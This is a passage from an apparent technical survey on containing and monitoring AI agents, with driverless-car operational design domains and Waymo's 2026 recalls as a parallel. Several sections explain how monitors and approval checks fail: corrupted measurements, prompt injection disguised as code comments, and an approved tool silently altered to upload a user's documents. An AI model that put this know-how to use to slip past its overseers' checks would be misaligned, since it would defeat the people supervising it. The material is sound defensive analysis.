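where *D* is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both, counting the whole company as 0, and *F* is a factor between 1 and 2 that reflects how sensitive the resources are. The method links one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, and if the greatest distance between anything the first can write and anything the second can read reaches a chosen threshold.

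In the example, the greatest distance is between the market-risk report, which belongs to finance, and an engineering policy that the deciding agent can also read. Both departments are in the operations division, so *D* is 1. With *F* at 1.75, the distance is 1.75 × 1/8, or 0.21875. Parisel sets the threshold at that value, so the method links the two agents. Since the deciding agent also controls the requesting agent's access, the method flags the pair. Neither agent exceeds Parisel's separate limit of 0.5 on an individual agent's reach, so reviewing each agent alone would have flagged neither.

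A threshold of 0.22 would have removed the warning, and so would taking away the deciding agent's access to the engineering policy, even though that policy plays no part in the decision. Without that access, the greatest distance would be about 0.055 (1.75 × 1/32), between two resources within finance. The requesting agent could influence the decision just as easily as before, but the method wouldn't flag it. Parisel leaves such short-range interactions to ordinary access controls and offers the method as a way to screen for arrangements that people should review. The method doesn't account for the order or timing of actions, and a flag doesn't show that anything harmful has happened. A company can also forbid particular combinations of permissions outright, as Noyan proposes, but somebody has to think of each combination first.

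### Scope creep

Permissions also tend to accumulate. A Claude Code user who is tired of approving commands can add an allow-rule, which lets matching shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had added at least one by hand. It says 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which run whatever program the agent writes. Allowing an interpreter is therefore almost the same as allowing everything. If these are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, nearly everyone who added a rule had in effect permitted any code. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week.

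Each rule may have been reasonable when the user added it. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising each call correctly and maintaining least privilege over the life of a permission. A system can do the first and still leave an agent with permissions it no longer needs. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary. Permissions will still build up under this approach unless something removes them.

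The danger of a broad rule depends on what else limits the agent. Without a sandbox, a Python program can do almost anything the developer can. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

The broad rules that auto mode suspends stay in the user's settings. They apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so a rule that a developer added for one afternoon's work may still let an agent run any code months later.

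## Operational design domains: limits on where a driverless car drives

A sandbox or a narrow credential limits the damage an agent can do, however badly it behaves. Nobody can confine a passenger-carrying driverless car this way, because it has to share the road with people it could hit. Its operator instead gathers evidence that it drives well in certain conditions and tries to keep it within them. Those conditions make up the car's operational design domain (ODD), which restrictions can partly enforce.

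### How engineers write down a domain

The usual definition of an operational design domain comes from J3016, the vocabulary of driving automation that the engineering society SAE maintains. It covers weather, place, time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, quotes the definition but objects that it leaves "operating condition" undefined. Shakeri also stresses that changing a car's sensors changes its domain.

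*Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard ISO 34503, sorts operating conditions under three headings. Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions, bridges and traffic lights. Environmental conditions are the weather, airborne particles, light and the data connection. Dynamic elements are whatever moves, including the car itself. PAS 1883, an earlier British specification, uses the same three headings.

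A short domain for an imaginary robotaxi company might look like this:

| Heading | Limit | What keeps the car to it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mapped streets inside the ring road, with no motorways | The route planner |
| Scenery | No closed lanes or flooded roads | Notices from the city; the car's sensors |
| Environment | 6 a.m. to midnight | The dispatch software |
| Environment | Rain up to 2.5 mm an hour; no fog, snow or ice | Forecasts before the ride; sensors during it |
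| Moving objects | Ordinary traffic, cyclists and pedestrians, but no police officers directing traffic | The car's cameras |
| Moving objects | The robotaxi's own speed up to 60 km/h, or 40 km/h in rain | The speed control, once the car has detected rain |

Under ISO's rules, a domain that includes a zone includes everything in that zone except what the description explicitly excludes. If the company lists the streets inside the ring road but forgets to exclude floods, it has in effect claimed that its cars can cope with them. ISO accepts that in practice no description will cover everything a car meets.

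The domain of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has far fewer limits. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a California regulator, describes a domain that includes freeways, city streets and rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The domain excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road, and the filing maps the permitted areas. These are the widest limits, and Waymo may tighten them from day to day, for instance around certain road features or in certain weather.

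A wide domain has fewer limits to monitor, but the car has to drive well in many more conditions. For example, a company that excludes fog needs a reliable way to detect it and get the car off the road, while a company that includes fog needs evidence that the car drives safely in it.

### A smaller claim to test

Without a domain, a company would have to show that its car drives safely on any road in any weather. The imaginary company above never has to test its cars on snow. Gyllenhammar and colleagues' *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* describes the domain as limiting the scope of both the verification and the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

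Engineers can derive test scenarios from the written description of the domain. ISO calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it, where the system should refuse to start driving. Once the tests support the claim that the car drives well enough inside the domain, nobody has to approve each manoeuvre. A passenger on a wet evening doesn't authorise every lane change, because the company has already judged that the car changes lanes well enough in those conditions. Approving each manoeuvre would also be impractical, since a person who decided every turn and use of the brake would effectively be driving.

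Deciding how much testing is enough is harder. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) requires at least 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one for ordinary cars, along with a safety case. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that such crashes happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles, so the safety case needs much other evidence.

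A company that wants a larger domain has to make its case to regulators again. In November 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved an expansion of Waymo's domain to areas including San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo also needed the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, to approve its updated passenger safety plan. The commission did so on 14 August 2026, nearly nine months after the DMV's approval, in a decision that also covered a new vehicle model (CPUC, 2026). Waymo says that its technology transfers well to new places, but that it still validates its cars in each new area before they drive there without a person at the wheel.

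### Keeping the car inside

Evidence that a car drives safely on dry roads is of little use if the car can end up on icy ones. Gyllenhammar and colleagues therefore argue that a safety case is incomplete until the car's designers have also ensured that it won't leave its domain.

Much of this work can happen before a ride starts. The dispatch software can refuse an address outside the map, the route planner can avoid motorways, and the operator can call the whole fleet in when a storm is coming. Under California's new rules, local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the company an electronic message, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes.

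Conditions can still change during the ride, so somebody or something has to monitor them. Shakeri shows what a monitor has to compute, using a simple system for motorways without pedestrians at speeds below 60 km/h. Each limit becomes a statement that is true or false at a particular time and place:

- *S*₁: road type = motorway
- *S*₂: pedestrian present = false
- *S*₃: speed < 60 km/h

The car is inside its domain at time *t* and place (*x*, *y*) only if

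*S*₁(*t*, *x*, *y*) ∧ *S*₂(*t*, *x*, *y*) ∧ *S*₃(*t*, *x*, *y*),

which means that all three statements hold there. A computer can check this almost instantly. The difficulty is in getting the values right, because the monitor works from what the sensors report. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, *S*₂ comes out true and the monitor concludes that all is well.

ISO also wants the monitor to forecast when the car will reach the edge of its domain, early enough for the car to respond. Sometimes the car can stay inside by driving differently. In ISO's example, a car that is allowed to drive at 70 km/h in dry weather slows to 40 km/h in rain. Otherwise it can hand control to a driver, if there is one, or move to a minimal risk condition. This is a stable state, usually a stop, in which the car poses as little danger as the situation allows. A robotaxi has no driver, so it needs to be able to reach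 that state by itself. Waymo's cars, for example, look for a safe place to pull over.

A coding agent that reaches a limit can stop and wait for an answer, but for a car in the middle lane of a freeway, stopping may be more dangerous than continuing to drive. The car therefore needs more warning before it reaches a limit on a freeway than on a side street.

A car that has stopped or can't interpret a situation may also ask a person elsewhere for help. California's rules set licensing and training standards for remote drivers, who can control the car, and for remote assistants, who advise it. This is oversight by exception, similar to having a coding agent ask for approval only before leaving its sandbox. Such oversight works only if the car detects that it needs help.

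### Limits on a map and limits a car has to see

The software can enforce a map boundary by comparing the car's position and route with stored coordinates. This doesn't require any skill at judging traffic, and it works equally well with a good driving system and a bad one, provided the system locates the car correctly and follows the route. Limits on operating hours work similarly.

Fog is different because something has to detect it before the rule can take effect. The same is true of a flooded road or an officer waving cars through a junction. These limits are only as reliable as the car's perception, which misses some cases, as the classifiers that review coding agents do.

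A low miss rate can still produce regular failures in a large fleet. In January 2026 Waymo was giving more than 450,000 paid driverless rides a week. Suppose, using invented rates, that one ride in 10,000 comes to a closed lane and the software fails to recognise 1% of those closures. At 450,000 rides a week, a car would drive into a closed lane about 23 times a year.

Operators can sometimes replace a limit that depends on the car's perception with one that software can enforce. If certain underpasses flood in heavy rain, the dispatcher can close them to the fleet whenever heavy rain is forecast. The fleet then loses some trips when the underpasses stay dry, but no car has to estimate the depth of the water. This works only partly for roadworks. A company can put a closure on its map if the road authority announces it, but a crew may start early or move along the road as it works, and then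 the car has to detect the cones.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes over their driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

Waymo itself compares the crash rate of its driverless cars with a benchmark, an estimate of how often human drivers crash. It makes separate comparisons for crashes with any reported injury, crashes with serious injuries, and crashes in which an airbag inflates. The result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, because human crash rates vary with the type of road and many minor crashes go unreported.

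There is less evidence from outside Waymo. In 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo staff compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. They found two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26. This is consistent with the company's own evidence, although Waymo took part in this study too.

The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the 82% difference, so Waymo's cars are very probably safer than human drivers on the mix of roads and conditions in which they have driven. This is much stronger evidence than anyone has published for a coding agent.

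The record is weaker evidence about any particular condition. According to Waymo's January 2026 filing, the human benchmarks are for surface streets, so the comparison can't show how the cars perform on freeways. Even within the tested conditions, an average can hide a weakness. Suppose human drivers have injury crashes at the same rate in all conditions, and 1% of Waymo's miles involve some unusual condition. Waymo's cars could have five times as many injury crashes as human drivers on those miles and 87% fewer on the rest, and they would still have about 82% fewer overall.

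Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, concludes that a domain should state how often each condition occurs as well as which conditions it includes, since otherwise nobody can tell whether a test result will carry over to real use. The paper's example is a program that tells cats from dogs, recognising 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs will correctly measure an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 of cats and 900 of dogs will correctly measure 86%.

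### Floods, closed lanes and a police car

Waymo's cars failed in several ways in 2026. If a car leaves its domain, its operator needs to set better boundaries, and if it crosses a boundary without detecting it, it needs better monitoring. If a car drives badly inside its domain, the evidence used to set the domain was wrong or incomplete, and enforcing its boundaries more strictly won't help.

**Flooded roads.** In the spring, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars after one failed to stop for floodwater, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Such a recall is mainly a software update. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the notice held by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reports that on faster roads, a car that detected a lane possibly too flooded to cross might slow down but not stop.

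So the software could detect the water and still respond wrongly. Waymo's California filing includes all rain and doesn't exclude floods. If the company used the same description elsewhere, the failure happened inside the operational design domain. Before it had a permanent fix, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which the cars could drive. According to NHTSA, it tightened the weather limits and updated the maps, and every affected car had these changes by 20 April.

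According to The Washington Times (2026), Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed freeway ramps and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo stopped its freeway rides and recalled 3,871 cars.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the car may have failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or done both. The second problem could lead a car to enter a closed lane even after recognising the closure.

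These cars failed inside their domain if closed lanes count as part of it. It makes more sense to count them, because any car that uses freeways regularly will encounter closures and has to be able to go around them. Waymo's filing also covers freeways and doesn't exclude construction, which under ISO's rule puts construction inside the domain. One could argue that the filing covers only areas accessible to a ride service, and that a closed lane isn't accessible. On that reading the cars left their domain, and at least some of them may not have detected it.

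Waymo began installing software to detect and avoid construction zones on 16 June, and returned to freeways on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which police drive ahead of traffic to slow it down (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it.

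This too looks like a failure inside the domain, since police vehicles are an infrequent but normal part of freeway traffic. The footage doesn't show whether the software misinterpreted what the police were doing or interpreted it correctly and responded badly.

The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson told KQED (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*) that the incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. So Waymo had already restricted the cars' operation, changed the software and eased the restrictions, and then the same kind of failure happened again.

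Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Rides on city streets continue, and Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

The cars had failed to handle closed freeway lanes, but a route planner can enforce a ban on freeways. A car that never enters a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, however poorly it recognises cones. The ban also rules out every other freeway trip, including the great majority that would have met no closure. The offline container involves the same kind of tradeoff.

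Waymo filed two more recalls later in November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person is directing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. The company had reportedly installed an update for the junctions but was still developing a remedy for the closed lanes. Map limits can't solve the junction problem as easily, because an officer may start directing traffic almost anywhere in a city.

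California's bar stays in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems. Potter reports that the DMV has given no timeline and wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions, so they don't contradict the crash record or add to a count of injury crashes. An operator who looked only at injuries would have seen no reason to stop, but the DMV acted because cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working.

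### Operating domains for software agents

Software agents could have operating domains too. Khlaaf's categories for AI systems in general include the field of application, the people involved, and characteristics protected by law or human rights standards, such as age and race. For each hazard, an assessor goes through the categories and records what applies. In one of Khlaaf's examples, the hazard is that a skin cancer classifier's training data leaves out part of the population. The trigger is using the classifier on darker skin, and the effect is a greater risk of missing a cancer.

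Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each intended use, even when the same hazard appears in several. These assessments help find risks before deployment, but they give a running agent little to check. A car can compare the rain with a limit of 2.5 mm an hour, whereas terms like "finance" or "end user" describe where a system works without setting a point at which it should stop.

A domain for the agent that repairs the invoicing program would have to be more concrete. One might borrow the three headings from the road standards:

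- **Scenery:** projects in Python with fewer than 50,000 lines of code and automated tests for the part that needs repair.
- **Environment:** approved versions of the tools and libraries, with no network connection and no access to live data.
- **Moving objects:** no other person or agent editing the same files, and no text from strangers among the material the agent reads.

A program could enforce most of these limits before the job starts by counting the lines, checking the versions and refusing a project that has no tests. A job that fails the check can go to a developer instead, just as a dispatcher can turn down a ride.

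Choosing the limits is much harder. Road engineers already knew that fog, ice and sharp bends cause trouble, so their committees could write a shared list of conditions with units of measurement. Nobody has an agreed list of the conditions that matter for an agent built on a language model. The number of lines of code may matter less than the quality of the tests, or whether two functions have confusingly similar names.

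Experiments sometimes reveal a condition that few people would have thought to specify. The agents that Yang and colleagues tested stayed within scope once each request stated its limits, so "the request states its limits" looks like a good candidate for a condition of an agent's domain. But like fog for a driverless car, this condition is harder to check than a map boundary. A form can require the user to enter limits, but someone still has to judge whether they are complete and correct.

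Hostile text is even harder to detect because, unlike fog, it may be deliberately disguised. An attacker may write a prompt injection to look like an ordinary comment in the code. Where the job allows it, restricting the sources the agent can read is safer than relying on a monitor to spot such text.

Wiesbrock also requires knowing how often conditions occur, which adds work. The evidence for a coding agent might come mostly from short, clear requests, while its users send long, vague ones. An operator could estimate the mix from past requests, but would first have to decide which differences between requests to count, and that again requires a list of relevant conditions.

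For now, a written domain is most convincing for an agent with a narrow job, such as the airline assistant that looks up tickets and issues refunds. Its operator can list the kinds of request it handles, test each kind and send the rest to a person. A general coding agent may work well on thousands of varied jobs without anyone knowing which features of those jobs its success depended on.

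## How changing conditions weaken a guarantee

Unless we know which features of its jobs an agent's success depended on, we can't tell whether a new set of jobs will suit it. A well-described domain has a milder form of this problem, because the mix of conditions inside it can change. Simple mathematics shows how much the failure rate can rise as a result.

### Two bounds on the new failure rate

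Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was tested and those in which it is used. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car that drives in the same city in winter and then in summer. The roads stay the same, but rain, darkness and glare become more or less frequent. Let *P*(*x*) be the share of test trips that took place in condition *x*, and *Q*(*x*) the same share for trips in use. There is a shift whenever *P* and *Q* differ, even if no condition is new.

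Let *r*(*x*) be the chance of failure on a trip in condition *x*. The old failure rate is the sum of *P*(*x*) × *r*(*x*) over all conditions, and the new rate is the same sum with *Q*(*x*) in place of *P*(*x*). If the mix of conditions changes but *r*(*x*) stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift, two bounds hold.

The additive bound is

new rate ≤ old rate + *d*.

Here *d* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any group of conditions. Extra failures can come only from conditions that have become more common. Even if the system failed on every extra trip in those conditions, those trips would make up only a share *d* of all trips.

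The multiplicative bound is

new rate ≤ *M* × old rate,

and it holds if no condition has become more than *M* times as common. Each condition then contributes at most *M* times as many failures as before.

Suppose fog used to occur on one trip in 1,000 and now occurs on one in 100, while every other condition has become slightly rarer. Then *d* is 0.009 and *M* is 10. If the old failure rate was one per million trips, the new rate could be up to ten per million under the multiplicative bound and about 9,000 per million under the additive bound, so the multiplicative bound is more useful when failures are rare.

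The bound gives no guarantee when something wholly new appears, because no finite *M* works if *P*(*x*) is zero and *Q*(*x*) isn't. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that methods that reweight old results to fit new conditions have the same limitation, since the old data must already include every condition in the new data. Even without anything wholly new, the ratio *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) may have no upper limit, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) describes such cases as quite common.

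The additive bound always exists, but *d* is hard to measure. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) prove a looser version, with an extra term in case the right answers have changed too. They point out that nobody can estimate *d* accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions. Instead, they train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and see how well it does. This needs no record of failures, but the resulting bound is useful only if a single model could do well in both settings.

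### A 500-fold rise

Suppose a driverless car fails on one trip in a million, and then a city introduces a new kind of temporary junction. One trip in a hundred now passes through one. The company has never tested its cars there, and they fail on 5% of those trips. The new failure rate is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005,

or about one trip in 2,000. That is roughly 500 times the old rate, although 99% of trips look exactly as they did before. The additive bound would have allowed a rate of about 1%, and the multiplicative bound would have set no limit at all.

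The company would need about 6,000 trips for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, but only about 300 for the same chance of meeting a new junction. A monitor that recognises the junction could therefore alert the company about twenty times sooner than waiting for a failure would.

But the car has to recognise new junctions very reliably. If it spots and safely avoids 90% of them, the other 10% still leave the failure rate at about 51 in a million. To get the rate down to two in a million, the car could miss only one new junction in 500.

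### What each kind of guarantee depends on

A characterisation depends on both the mix of conditions and the agent's behaviour in each, so it starts to weaken as soon as either changes. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) measured this for a robot controller that declines to act when the risk looks too high. The controller's 5% limit on violations held when the set of objects changed, but failed when the noise went beyond the calibrated range. The median violation rate was 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. At 0.25 the controller was also less cautious, acting in 84% of cases compared with 78% under normal conditions.

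A restriction such as the offline container doesn't depend on how often anything happens. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows when the same is true of a gate that can make mistakes. The gate has to draw up a complete set of permitted actions from its own measurements, and the agent must have no way around it. The chance of a violation is then at most the gate's chance of error at each step, added up over all the steps, plus the chance that the fallback is designed wrongly. With 1,000 steps, an error chance of one in 100,000 at each step and a 0.1% chance of a faulty fallback design, the limit is 1.1%, even if somebody swaps the agent halfway through.

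The guarantee doesn't hold if the gate tests each proposal separately, because the gate's misses can accumulate as an agent keeps trying. A more persistent agent would weaken the guarantee even if the gate stayed the same.

### Approved tools and permissions that change

A restriction can also fail even when its mechanism works correctly, because its rules identify things by name, and what a name refers to can change.

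*ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper", which a user installs and approves. Its provider later changes it to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload what it finds. The name and version number stay the same, so the user sees no new request for approval. According to *MCP-38* (2026), programs that use the Model Context Protocol don't alert users when a tool's definition changes. Anthropic distinguishes local tools from remote ones for this reason. A company can read a local tool's code and stay on one version, but a remote tool can change at any time after approval.

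A program could store a cryptographic fingerprint of each tool's definition, check it before every call and ask the user for approval again if it has changed. This check takes very little time, but it can't detect when the provider of a remote tool changes the code without changing the definition. Anthropic advises running unreviewed remote tools on fake data first, which is sensible, but the provider can still change the code after the trial. Limiting what the tool receives is more dependable. If a wallpaper tool can't open the documents folder, its provider can't use it to upload the documents.

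Permissions can change in the same way. Leon, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, describes keys that developers had placed openly in web pages to display Google's maps. For years Google had told developers that these keys weren't secrets. But if somebody enabled Google's Gemini AI service in the same project, an old key without restrictions could also give access to Gemini, including files the owner had uploaded there, and nobody received a warning. A scan of public web pages found 2,863 such keys, and one of Google's own had been public since at least February 2023, before Gemini existed. Google at first called the behaviour intended, then reclassified it as a bug and began blocking the exposed keys.

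The keys worked for "every service enabled in this project", which had come to include a sensitive one, although neither the keys nor the check on them had changed. A key restricted by name to the maps service would have stayed harmless.

The data inside a boundary can also become more sensitive. Suppose a colleague copies customers' bank details into the invoicing project's folder to test a report. The agent already had permission to read the folder, so no access rule changes and no alert goes out. But somebody judged the worst outcome inside the boundary tolerable when the folder held only code. A scan for bank details before each session would catch this particular change if the scanner recognises the format.

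### Checking assumptions while the agent runs

An operator can write down a guarantee's assumptions and have a program check them while the agent works. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends listing such assumptions for each learned component, including its sensor quality and response times. When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead of passing on a guess.

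For the invoice agent, the operator might go through four steps:

1. List the assumptions: the container has no network, the tools match their stored fingerprints, and the folder holds no customer data.
2. Choose a measurement for each one that the agent can't influence. The host computer should report whether the network is off, because a compromised program inside the container could give a false answer.
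3. Decide when to check. A program that looks once a minute and takes ten seconds to stop the agent can leave a broken assumption in place for 70 seconds. That may be acceptable for a slow loss, but a leak calls for a check before each use.
4. Decide what happens when an assumption fails or a measurement is missing.

The program can't check an assumption that nobody listed. It also depends on measurements that an attacker may be able to corrupt, even when their source is authenticated. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies mobile phone networks whose monitors rely on reports from handsets. An attacker can use a phone to cause a bad signal and then report it truthfully, so the report passes every security check. In the network Al-Eryani analysed, three counters that the attacker couldn't influence raised the number of corrupted measurements the monitor could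 tolerate from two to six.

Even honest measurements may not be enough. Wan and colleagues consider two situations that look similar to the monitor, where an action is safe in one and unsafe in the other. Let *a* be the chance of wrongly permitting the action, *b* the chance of wrongly refusing it, and *δ* the total variation distance between what the monitor observes in the two situations. They prove that

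*a* + *b* + *δ* ≥ 1.

If *δ* is 0.2 and the operator accepts a 1% chance of permitting the unsafe action, the monitor has to refuse the safe one at least 79% of the time. The operator can lower that minimum by using a better sensor, but not by choosing a different threshold.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs, may catch a change that nobody thought to list. It scores how much each input differs from the training data, and the system rejects inputs that score above a threshold or refers them to a person. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combines such detectors with models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The combined system flags anything that looks unsafe or unfamiliar, and it can catch kinds of failure missing from its training data.

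However, it is hard to define what makes an input look new. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) examine a popular family of detectors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty or on its internal representation of the input. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be unsure about a blurred cat and confident that a fox is a dog, so a detector that relies on its uncertainty could flag the familiar cat and miss the unfamiliar fox. Li and colleagues argue that these errors come from measuring the wrong thing, and that larger models and more data don't remove them.

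A detector can score a single input almost immediately, but it will miss a change in how often familiar kinds of input occur. If vague requests rise from 1% to 2% of an agent's jobs, an operator who counts them would need about 800 jobs to have an 80% chance of noticing, using a test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos, 2026) proposes a monitor that considers how long a mismatch lasts as well as its size, because a single odd reading may be a faulty sensor. Waiting for each extra reading makes a false alarm less likely, but it also delays the response to a sudden change, and the system meanwhile keeps running on a model that may no longer apply. The paper also cautions that an alarm threshold fitted to past data doesn't guarantee a particular rate of false alarms.

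### Switching to a simpler controller

When a monitor detects a problem, a backup has to take over. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001, a capable but unverified controller normally runs the system while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A decision module tracks the system's state and switches to the simpler controller before the system leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Aerospace engineers have applied this pattern to flight control and spacecraft. The capable controller doesn't need to be verified, so engineers can update it without repeating the whole safety argument.

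The switch to the fallback controller has to come early enough for the vehicle to stop safely. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop if its fallback controller brakes at 4 metres per second squared. If detecting the problem and switching take half a second, the vehicle covers another 10 metres before it starts braking. The decision module must therefore act at least 60 metres before an obstacle, even if the capable controller would have steered around it.

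This caution is the main drawback. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain that the capable controller gets only as much freedom as the fallback's certified region allows. They prepare several fallback controllers for a mobile robot and choose between them according to the situation, which enlarges the region.

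The decision module can't react to dangers it doesn't measure, and the fallback may share a fault with the controller it replaces. According to *GURU*, the main concern about shared faults in nuclear plants is a software fault common to every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. For the same reason, a second copy of the same language model would make a poor fallback for the first.

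Software agents may also have no safe state to return to. Stopping works for an agent editing files that have a backup, but it doesn't help once an agent has sent an email, so that agent has to be stopped before it sends. Stopping can also be unsafe for a robot, for example when it is balancing or carrying a load (*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, 2026).

### Reducing autonomy by degrees

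An operator can reduce an agent's autonomy in steps instead of switching straight from full autonomy to a fallback. Bensalem and colleagues propose an "autonomy envelope" that sets the level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and how long the agent may work before a checkpoint. These limits tighten as conditions get worse. The invoice agent might normally take 40 actions between checkpoints. If it meets an unfamiliar library, it might lose permission to install software and have to stop for a checkpoint after ten actions. If the project turns out to have no tests, it might be allowed only to propose changes.

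If each action takes 30 seconds, an agent limited to ten actions between checks can work for five minutes before anyone looks. The reviewer then needs time to understand what happened. The operator also needs evidence that the agent behaves acceptably at each level, and may have evaluated it only at the highest. An agent used to running tests could do worse when it can't run them.

Bensalem and colleagues also want guarantees to weaken gradually instead of lapsing at the first breach of an assumption. They propose contracts in which a breach of size *ε* weakens the guarantee by at most an amount proportional to *ε*. Suppose a robot moves at one metre per second, and its contract guarantees that it stops within half a metre if its sensor responds within a tenth of a second. If the sensor takes two-tenths of a second, an ordinary contract guarantees nothing, but one that degrades gradually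 could still guarantee that the robot stops within 0.6 metres.

This works for distances and times because engineers can measure them, but nobody has a comparable measure for the meaning of a plan. "Delete the old invoices" and "delete the odd invoices" differ by one letter but have different effects, while two plans in different words may do the same thing. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that agents also lack both an automatic way to work out from observed breaches how far an assumption can be relaxed and a sound method for updating contracts piece by piece. Agents still need a monitor to detect when they leave their domain altogether, and lasting changes still require new certification.

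A guarantee that weakens in proportion to the size of the shift may also weaken too much when failures must be rare. The additive bound is one such guarantee, since a shift of size *d* raises the failure rate by at most *d*. If *d* is 0.01, a guarantee of at most one failure in a million becomes a guarantee of at most about one in a hundred.

### Testing again after a change

New tests can restore a characterisation, but they take the longest. By the rule of three, it takes three million trips without a failure to support a limit of one failure per million trips. After an update to the language model, Bensalem and colleagues would keep the structure of their contracts but re-estimate every probability from new runs.

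Frequent updates can prevent evidence from building up. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) restricts its results to periods between significant software updates or changes of environment. If a fleet gives 450,000 rides a week and is significantly updated every week, no one could establish from its rides that any single version fails less than about once in 150,000 rides, unless some evidence from earlier versions carries over.

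Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues offer a way to carry over part of it. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure can then replace about 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because the result also depends on the assessor's confidence in the comparison. The method assumes the software stays the same, and it relies on a judgement the company in the junction example would probably have got wrong, since 99% of its trips hadn't changed.

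It may be safer to take a new sample than to correct the old one. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), a paper on electricity grids, explains that a correction requires knowing how much more common each condition has become, which the operator doesn't know. It instead recalibrates on a fresh sample from current conditions. But a fresh sample of 100 trips would miss the new junction more than a third of the time, and nobody starts testing again until someone notices a change. Waymo's cars returned to freeways after a software fix and then entered another closure.

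### Monitoring conditions or actions

Checking conditions takes less work than checking actions when the conditions change slowly and have definite values. In a job of 40 actions, a program can check once that the container is offline and lock that setting, whereas a classifier would have to judge up to 40 actions. Checking the setting is also more reliable for this purpose, because it doesn't require working out what the agent is trying to do.

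The advantage of monitoring conditions depends on knowing which ones matter. A container's network setting has a clear link to leaks, but there is no known link like this for the quality of a coding agent's work. A monitor could therefore report that every listed condition holds while the agent does badly. Checking the work itself doesn't require a list of what could make it go wrong.

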